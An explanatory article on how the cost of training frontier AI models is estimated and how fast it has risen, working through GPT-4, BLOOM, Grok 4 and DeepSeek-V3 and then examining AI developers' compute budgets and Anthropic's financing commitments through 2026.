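# The cost of training frontier AI models and how fast it is rising

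## What counts as the cost of training a model, and how is it estimated?

An AI model acquires its abilities during training, when computers run it over huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. Developers use hundreds or many thousands of specialised AI chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), running in parallel for weeks or months. The run that produces the finished model is called the final training run. The smaller experiments and failed attempts that precede it use the same kind of chips and also cost money.

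Companies rarely publish their training costs, so outsiders have to estimate them. The most detailed attempt is *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. The paper defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top ten in training compute when it was released. Epoch's database of notable models contained 41 that qualified, dating from October 2015 to the end of 2023. The team also collected 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip, of which 52 were purchase prices and 90 were rental rates. They found that costs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, though this figure depends on what counts as a cost.

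### Four measures, one model

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how much the choice matters.

| Measure | What it covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | The value the hardware loses during the final run, plus electricity | About $40 million |
| Acquisition cost | The up-front price of all the chips, servers and networking in the cluster | About $800 million |
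| Cloud-price cost | The final run at the hourly price of renting the same chips | About twice the amortized cost, on average across models |
| Development cost | The final run, experiments, evaluation, fine-tuning and research staff | About $90 million for amortized hardware alone |

GPT-4's acquisition cost of $800 million is twenty times its amortized cost of $40 million because the cluster is still usable after the training run. Its owner can train other models on it or use it to serve customers, so only part of its value counts toward the cost of GPT-4. The acquisition cost is the better guide to how much capital a newcomer needs, and the amortized cost to the economics of a company that trains one model after another. Arguments about unusually cheap models, including DeepSeek's, often go wrong because people compare different kinds of cost.

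Cloud prices are simple to use because one hourly rate already includes electricity, networking and upkeep. But the rate also includes the cloud company's profit, and most frontier developers own their chips or negotiate private rates, so Cottier and colleagues expected this method to overstate what developers paid. The two methods don't always differ by a factor of two. For Grok 4, a later model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI tried both and got $490 million each time, using a rental price of roughly $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip.

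### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Every method of estimating the final run's cost needs the chip-hours, meaning the number of chips times the hours they ran. Sometimes the developer reports this figure. Otherwise, the estimator divides the training compute by the speed each chip achieved. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, gives the usual shortcut for a language model's training compute, which is about 6 × parameters × training tokens (fragments of words) × passes through the data. Chips in large runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of their theoretical peak speed, because they spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

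To estimate the price of GPU hardware, Cottier and colleagues took the earliest GPU price they could find and multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server (1.66 for Nvidia's A100, where they had actual prices to compare), then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Google has never sold its TPUs, so the team had to guess their price by taking the geometric mean of a low estimate based on manufacturing costs and a high one based on the price of a comparable GPU. For the fourth-generation TPU, the two estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, and their geometric mean was about $5,200.

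The hardware then loses value as better chips come out. The study ties this loss to the rate at which GPUs improve in performance per dollar, *r* = 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 1.38. A chip that has been available for *t* years when training starts has this value left:

> Start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ exp(*t* × *r* × ln 10)

After one year that is 72% of the purchase price. The amortized cost of the run is the further value that disappears while it lasts:

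> Amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × *r* × ln 10

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and *r* × ln 10 is about 0.322, so a chip used for a full year loses about 32% of its starting value. The formula is a linear approximation. The exact exponential formula gives 28% for a year-long run, but the difference is negligible for runs of a few months.

Electricity comes on top:

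> Energy cost = electricity price × rated power of the hardware × share of rated power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average and TPUs 43%. They added 10% for cooling and power distribution at the largest technology companies and 25% elsewhere. The cloud-price formula is the rental price per chip-hour times the number of chip-hours. They used the rental price for a three-year commitment by default, because the quotes they had requested from providers were well below public list prices.

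On average across the frontier models, AI chips make up 44% of the amortized cost of the final training run, other server parts 29%, networking 17% and electricity 9%.

### BLOOM, step by step

BLOOM is one of very few large models for which both the computing resources and the cost are public. More than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project built the 176-billion-parameter model, and in 2022 they trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Cottier and colleagues give only their results for BLOOM, so the steps below are reconstructed from their inputs.

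1. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the server and 1.23 for the network gives about $30,600 per chip.
2. The study assumes that buyers receive a new GPU 90 days after it goes on sale, which for the A100 means August 2020. BLOOM's run began in March 2022, just under 1.6 years later, and by then the $30,600 had shrunk to about $18,400.
3. $18,400 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760 is about $0.68 per chip-hour.
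4. At the study's figure of 1,161,261 chip-hours, the run comes to about $0.79 million before energy.

The energy use is fairly well documented. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the chips used 433,196 kilowatt-hours and that keeping the rest of the cluster switched on used another 256,646. At about 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, an American industrial rate that Epoch AI uses in a later cost model, this electricity would cost just under $60,000, bringing the total to about $0.84 million. Cottier and colleagues give their amortized estimate as $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another, and their cloud-price estimate as $2 million.

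Two of the study's inputs don't quite match BLOOM's training run. The $15,000 price is for the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, but BLOOM's chips had 80. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) also reported 1,082,990 chip-hours, 7% fewer than the study used, which would lower the estimated cost before energy to $0.73 million. The error would have been larger without a record of chip-hours. The shortcut formula gives BLOOM about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. At the speed the study quotes, 150 trillion operations per second per chip, that would take about 716,000 chip-hours, a third less than the real run.

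The whole BLOOM project, including experiments, received a grant of about €3 million. Luccioni and colleagues attributed 37.24% of the project's energy use to the final run, and Cottier and colleagues applied that share to the grant to get about $1.2 million. Energy use is an imperfect proxy for cost. The final run's share of chip-hours was only 31%, but most of the other hours ran on older, weaker chips, so the energy share is probably the fairer measure. With either share, the result is closer to the amortized estimate than to the cloud-price estimate. This is still a rough check, and BLOOM's own developers had trouble estimating the cost. In *Training cost estimate*, a contributor, teven, replaced a figure of $7–15 million on the model's public page with $2–5 million in cloud computing, "including preliminary experiments".

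### Experiments and staff

Development cost is the hardest of the four to estimate, and Cottier and colleagues attempted it for only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3.

They first scaled up the computing to include work beyond the final training run. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added at least 14% to the computing for its main run, and this must be an underestimate because it leaves out failed runs and discarded experiments. OPT-175B's developers thought their total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. About 63% of BLOOM's computing went on something other than the final model. From cases like these, the team settled on a range of 1.2 to 4 times the computing for the final run, with a median of 2.2, which raises the estimate for GPT-4 from $40 million to about $90 million.

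This range now looks low for the leading companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at only about 10 to 23% of spending on research computing at three companies, although that spending also covers work that belongs to no single model.

Staff costs required more guesswork. The team counted the contributors named on each model's paper: 25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. They assumed that a typical contributor had spent between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on the model, with a median of 20%. They estimated pay from two websites that collect salary data, one of which supplied figures only for Google software engineers. Including equity (company shares given as pay), taxes and benefits, the estimate was between $210,000 and $690,000 a year per person, with a median of $330,000. For GPT-4, the median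 values give a staff cost of about $19 million per year of development. The count excludes operations and data-centre staff.

On these assumptions, research staff account for 29 to 49% of development cost, hardware for 47 to 64% and energy for only 2 to 6%. Excluding equity reduces the staff share to between 19 and 33%. Equity is a real cost to shareholders, but its value at a young private company is very uncertain, as Cottier and colleagues note about OpenAI in its early years.

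The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high. Google trained the model on its own TPUs, which cost it less than chips from an outside supplier, so the hardware cost is unusually small. The long contributor list also inflates the staff cost. Cottier and colleagues thought their staff estimate might be too high even though they assumed that the 428 people in the Gemini paper's loosest category of contributor each gave only about 1% of their time.

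More recently, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's company-wide expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for computing for research and training and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. That leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that computing still costs more than staff and that staff remain a substantial expense.

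### How wrong a single estimate can be

Cottier and colleagues tested their method by drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range and recalculating the cost many times. The 90% interval for the amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. That gives a range of $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4, whose central estimate is $40 million, and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, whose central estimate is $30 million. Acquisition costs are less uncertain, at 0.5 to 2 times the central estimate for GPUs, because calculating them doesn't require an estimate of how long the training run lasted. Most of the uncertainty in the amortized cost comes from the price of the chips and from the number of chip-hours, which the team took to be accurate only within a factor of three.

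The estimate for GPT-4 may be even less certain. OpenAI has not disclosed the hardware it used or how long the training run lasted, and Epoch's figure for the model's training compute relies on secondhand reporting. Epoch's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, meaning it may be off by a factor of 31 in either direction.

Estimates of cost growth are more reliable than cost estimates for individual models. If the allowance for servers is wrong by the same proportion for every model, all the estimates shift together and the growth rate stays the same.

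The estimates also depend on how depreciation is calculated. Raising the depreciation rate *r* from 0.14 to 0.18 increases them by only 10% on average, and even a rate of 0.3 adds just 30%, because faster depreciation lowers the chips' value at the start of the run but increases the share of that value lost during it. Changing the depreciation rule has a larger effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), a forerunner of the 2024 study, writes off the hardware in equal parts over two years. Applied to BLOOM's $30,600 per chip, that rule gives about $1.75 per chip-hour and $2.0 million for the run, which happens to match the cloud-price estimate. Part of the usual gap between the methods may therefore come from different assumptions about how long a chip stays useful.

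The second outside check, on OPT-175B, gave the opposite result to BLOOM's. The model's training log records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and the amortized estimate of $700,000 was 65% too low. Cottier and colleagues suspected either that the cluster cost more per hour than its number of GPUs would imply or that the developers' hourly figure was only approximate. An hourly charge for a cluster also looks much like a rental price, which would bias the comparison towards the cloud method. Two checks with opposite results, on models that cost a million or two dollars each, provide little support for estimates in the tens of millions.

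The 2024 study leaves out the cost of acquiring training data, the interest on money borrowed to buy hardware, and the cost of the data centre that houses the cluster. Only the data-centre cost is easy to estimate. According to a May 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The omitted data-centre cost is less than the remaining 40%, because that share also includes networking and electricity, which the 2024 study counts.

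A separate Epoch AI estimate puts computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power and everything else, from cooling equipment to land, at $14 billion. In Epoch's cost model, the annual cost is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking and 13% for facilities, because buildings outlast servers. At those rates, the omitted facilities would add roughly a quarter to the yearly hardware bill, which is well inside the error range of any single estimate. The lifespan of the equipment again matters more. In the same model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

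## How fast have costs risen, and what do they stand at now?

### The trend from 2016 to 2023

Cottier and colleagues picked their 41 frontier models from 276 that had an estimate of training compute. They left out fine-tuned versions of models already on the list to avoid counting the same run twice. To measure how fast costs had grown, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date (log-linear regression). A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that costs multiply by the same factor every year, and the slope gives that factor.

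| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 | 41 |
| Amortized cost, without TPU-trained models | About 3 times | 2.4 to 3.7 | 22 |
| Cloud-price cost | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 | 36 |
| Acquisition cost | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 | 40 |

Costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, doubling roughly every nine months. The trend line explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so individual models often sit far above or below it. Still, estimates based on cloud prices show nearly the same growth rate as those based on amortized costs, even though the two methods differ by a factor of two on the cost of a typical model.

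Cottier and colleagues reran the regression under other assumptions, most of which had little effect on the growth rate. Varying the depreciation rate between 0.10 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year made no significant difference. Moving the assumed chip purchase date and the start of training together by 90 days in either direction left the growth rate unchanged. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top ten gave similar results.

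The choice of models can matter more. Selecting models by how far they stood above the long-run compute trend, instead of by rank, made the cost trend flatter because that rule excludes many of the earlier models. Removing the models trained on Google's TPUs raised the growth rate to about 3x per year.

The TPU result is uncertain because it relies on guesses about TPU prices. The estimates are about $5,000 for every generation from 2015 to 2021, while the price of Nvidia's leading chip rose from about $5,700 in 2016 to $15,000 in 2020. If the later TPUs cost Google more than $5,000, the true growth rate across all 41 models is higher than 2.4 times per year.

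The acquisition figure also suggests that the estimates depend on which models are included. If amortized costs grew 2.4 times a year while training runs became about 1.2 times longer each year, the clusters should have become about twice as expensive each year, but the regression gave 2.5 times. Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference to the two analyses covering slightly different models.

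### Why costs rise more slowly than computing

Training compute has grown faster than cost. Epoch AI puts its growth at about 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year since 2010 for the most notable models of all kinds. Costs lag behind because each dollar buys more computing every year:

> Cost growth ≈ compute growth ÷ growth in compute per dollar

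The 2024 study's hardware figure, a 1.38-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, explains only part of the gap between compute growth and cost growth. Dividing compute growth of 4.1 times a year by 1.38 gives cost growth of about 3.0 times a year, and dividing 5 by 1.38 gives 3.6, both well above 2.4.

Number formats probably explain some of the rest. The 1.38 figure is for chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, but developers have moved to formats with 16 bits or fewer, which newer chips process much faster. Cottier and colleagues acknowledged that this would raise the rate but did not estimate by how much. The prices they list allow a rough estimate. Nvidia's P100 offered 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second for $5,699 in 2016, and the A100 offered 312 trillion for $15,000 in 2020. That is 6.2 times as much computing per dollar in just under four years, or growth of about 1.6 times a year.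 Dividing 4.1 by 1.6 gives about 2.6, which is close to the measured trend. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier, getting more training out of the same chip-hours.

There may also be little left to explain. Without the TPU-trained models, costs grew about 3 times a year, which is the rate expected from the 32-bit figure and compute growth of 4.1 times a year. The growth rates cover different years and different sets of models, so they can't show which account is right. They do suggest that the cost of training language models has been rising faster than the 2024 trend. If compute grows 5 times a year, their costs would rise about 3.1 times a year even with the faster hardware gain of 1.6 times a year.

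### The billion-dollar projection

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4, the costliest model in their data, at $40 million in March 2023. The start of 2027 is about 3.8 years later:

> $40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Annual growth factors of 2.0 and 2.9, the ends of the 90% interval, give $0.56 billion and $2.3 billion. The uncertainty about GPT-4's cost is larger. If it cost between $12 million and $160 million, the same calculation would give $0.3 billion to $4.5 billion. The date when the trend reaches a billion dollars is less sensitive than the amount. If GPT-4 cost twice the estimate, that date would come only nine or ten months sooner.

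Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected much faster growth than the trend. In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein, he forecast that single training runs would cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two years. The trend gives about $190 million for the end of 2024 and $590 million for April 2026. Cottier and colleagues took Amodei to mean amortized costs, but he may have meant a broader measure, such as acquisition cost.

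The acquisition cost of the hardware used to train frontier models passed $1 billion some time ago. Starting from $800 million for GPT-4 and growing 2.5 times a year, it would have reached about $5 billion by April 2025. That month, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* described the largest systems as having more than 100,000 chips and hardware costs in the billions.

The projection was for amortized cost, however, and the highest well-documented estimate of that is $490 million, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That was above the trend, which gives about $310 million for that month. But in July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and by December 2026 the trend line had passed $1 billion with no public estimate to match it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost in Epoch's database up to July 2026, adjusted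 for inflation, and finds that it has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Over three years and four months, that is about 2.0 times a year, the bottom of the study's interval.

Epoch has cost estimates for only some of the models in its database, so a more expensive run could easily be missing from a record of this kind.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the statement to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that outsiders generally overestimate the computing Claude needs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards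 the model for good results.

The cost estimate for Grok 4 works out to about $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. At that price, most of the year's Claude models would have cost less than $100 million each to train, under a tenth of the projected figure. Newer chips would lower that cost, and expensive short-term rentals would raise it. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the estimate may not apply to OpenAI or Google.

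"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also expects a bigger run, which he says is delayed until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, that run would cost about $1.5 billion, or $0.9 billion after a year and a half of hardware progress at 1.38 times a year. So if Nesov is right, a run costing about a billion dollars would start around the time the 2024 study expected a finished model at that price. He is guessing from outside the company, so his figures are much weaker evidence than Anthropic's own statement.

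The highest public estimate so far is about half the projected amount. Individual estimates can be off by a factor of three or four, so this gap isn't enough to reject the trend. But it does make the faster versions of the trend, and Amodei's forecasts, look unlikely for the cost of a single final run.

### Company budgets have grown faster

Company accounts show much larger sums. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 total $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and training and the rest for inference (running finished models for customers). These estimates are based on press reports of projections that the company made near the end of that year. The more recent figures come from Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a bill of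 $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

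Some of this growth comes from higher prices for the same chips rather than from more computing. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute, $5.0 billion worth, under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year deals, according to its filing.

Anthropic's staff costs have also risen, from $489 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.71 billion a year later, of which $1.1 billion was stock-based pay. Its compute and infrastructure costs are now nearly six times its staff costs.

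### How much of the money goes on training?

These totals exceed training costs mainly because they include inference, the computing used to serve customers. Epoch estimates that inference made up 40% of Anthropic's computing bill in 2025. Downing reports that most of the bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and that less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. The apparent fall in inference's share may be partly an accounting effect, since Epoch had to infer the 2025 inference cost from a reported profit margin. Research and development took more than half of the $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026, so Anthropic spent over $4.4 billion on research computing in those six months, more than in all of 2025.

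Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI calculates from these accounts that MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year. Research made up 79% of computing spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai. Both had little revenue and presumably few customers to serve, so the research share of a company's computing spending is a poor measure of how ambitious its models are.

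Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its research computing among different kinds of work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of research computing and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research by AI agents involves running models as well as training them, so some of the "research" budget is presumably spent on inference. The two percentages don't show how much computing went to final training runs.

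The best available estimate of final training runs' share of research computing is still Denain and Wu's 10 to 23%, based on three companies. If Anthropic's share was similar in 2025, its final runs that year cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion in total. The share has probably been shrinking. If the cost of a final run grows 2.4 times a year while the company's total computing bill grows 4 times, the run's share of the bill falls by 40% a year.

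It has also become harder to say where a final run begins and ends. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, and Anthropic presents this as evidence of how much reinforcement learning can add. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI also keep pretraining existing models and release versions along the way. If several products come out of one long run, any division of its cost among them is arbitrary.

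"Training cost" is now most useful as a term for a company's annual spending on computing for research and training, which was about $4.1 billion at Anthropic in 2025. The amortized cost of a final run is still the only measure that allows a comparison with the models of 2016 to 2023, but it is a poor guide to what a company must spend to stay at the frontier. At less than $100 million, the final run for most of the 2026 Claude models would cost no more than about 2% of Anthropic's research computing for half a year.

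## Who can pay, and can the spending keep growing?

Cottier and colleagues concluded in 2024 that if costs kept rising, only a few large companies and governments could finance frontier models. Since then, the leading developers' budgets have grown faster than the cost of their final training runs, yet smaller developers have stayed close behind them.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference, measured in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

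| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

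The last column assumes a world total of 16 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reaches that figure by assuming a three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use. With that total, the five developers had 38% of the world's AI computing power. If the delay is six months, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to 51%.

The estimate for OpenAI is relatively firm because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Google and Meta don't say how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories, cloud customers and the systems that recommend content and advertising. DeepMind could therefore have had much less computing power than OpenAI, or more.

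The list includes no governments or Chinese companies, though Epoch picked five leading developers and didn't survey everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and as recently as 2023 Anthropic's whole compute and infrastructure bill was $433 million. Anthropic has since joined the largest users of compute by persuading customers, investors and suppliers to fund it, so a company's size is a poor guide to whether it can pay.

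### What followers pay

The best-known evidence against the 2024 conclusion is the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave as the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The final run took about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

> 2.79 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

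The $5.6 million figure is the cost of the final run at cloud prices. It excludes staff, hardware purchases and, as DeepSeek's technical report stated, earlier research and experiments. If the final run took 10 to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing, the range Denain and Wu found at three other companies, all of that computing would have cost $24 million to $56 million. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the cluster would have cost about $80 million to buy.

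At cloud prices, GPT-4's final training run would have cost roughly $80 million, about 14 times the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's. That is a large saving for a model that came out 21 months later and did at least as well on most benchmarks. The ratio rises to more than 140 if the $5.6 million is compared with GPT-4's acquisition cost of $800 million, but that compares the price of renting hardware with the price of buying it.

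The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai better show what it costs to run a company that follows the frontier. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $190 million a year, and Z.ai spent $183 million in half a year, or about $370 million a year. Those annual rates are 5% and 9% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. Both companies also depended on investors. By Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax had total expenses of $314 million and revenue of $53 million, and Z.ai had total expenses of $312 million and revenue of $27 million.

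Such budgets are far more than a university or an ordinary start-up could afford, but they are small next to Anthropic's. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind the leading models in quality. The true gap would be wider if companies are keeping stronger models for internal use.

### Why leading costs more while catching up costs less

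Better chips and training methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Leading developers spend the savings on larger training runs, while followers can spend less. Followers also avoid some failed experiments because they can read about methods that worked and train their models on the output of stronger ones.

The comparison between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough speed for this. A 14-fold fall in 21 months is about 4.5 times a year. GPT-4's cost is so uncertain that the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 10 times a year, and one pair of models is thin evidence, but 4.5 will do for an illustration. Suppose a frontier run costs $100 million today and frontier costs grow 2.4 times a year. In a year's time:

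- a new frontier run costs $240 million;
- a run that matches today's frontier costs $100 million ÷ 4.5, or about $22 million.

A developer willing to stay a year behind the leader would pay about an eleventh as much. Staying only three months behind would cost about 55% as much, because costs would have had less time to fall.

Running a model of a given quality is also getting cheaper, though estimates of how fast vary widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell by a factor of 13 a year. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that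 the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Prices across the market have fallen more slowly. The quality-adjusted price index in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.1. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models write long chains of reasoning, and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell. The index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts its estimated rate of decline by 0.49 log points a year.

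The cost of running models affects who can afford to train them. Roodman and Bye found that the running cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after that level is first reached, by 66% in a quarter. A developer that spends heavily to reach that level first may have only a few months to charge a premium.

So far the damage to Anthropic's revenue looks limited. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, but that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

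The 2024 conclusion therefore holds for companies that want to lead, but it's too strong for those willing to follow. Catching up costs little enough that any developer with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars can match last year's abilities, and people who train nothing can get them from open-weight models. A newcomer trying to lead doesn't get these savings, because it has no stronger model to learn from and can't wait a year for costs to fall.

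### How Anthropic pays for its computing

A company can stay at the frontier without buying much hardware if it commits to paying for data centres that other companies build and own, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

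*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, against third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, but the bills are spread over nearly two decades and the comparison uses revenue from a single quarter. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a slightly later total with a timetable, which can be used to calculate yearly averages.

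| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

None of this money has been spent yet. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum due to Google at $121.3 billion, to Amazon at $110.0 billion and to Microsoft at $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver. Some other deals are less binding. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for xAI's data centres, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

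Anthropic has several sources of money to set against these bills.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, equal to an annual rate of $68 billion. That is slightly less than the computing bills due over the next twelve months. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

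**Equity.** In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock-market listing had raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion.

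**Debt.** Companies that buy chips or build data centres for Anthropic's use do most of the borrowing, but some of the credit comes directly from a supplier. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Broadcom's notes pay Anthropic's chip rent, and that the interest compounds instead of being due in cash. At 9%, each dollar borrowed this way would grow to $1.54 owed after five years.

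At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The November share sales bring that to about $264 billion before fees, more than three times the next year's commitments. If Anthropic put all of it towards the bills due by the end of 2030, it would still need about $188 billion more, or $44 billion a year. Revenue of $68 billion a year could probably cover that after staff and other costs, but little would be left.

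The danger is a fall in revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In October, before it had the money from the listing, Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

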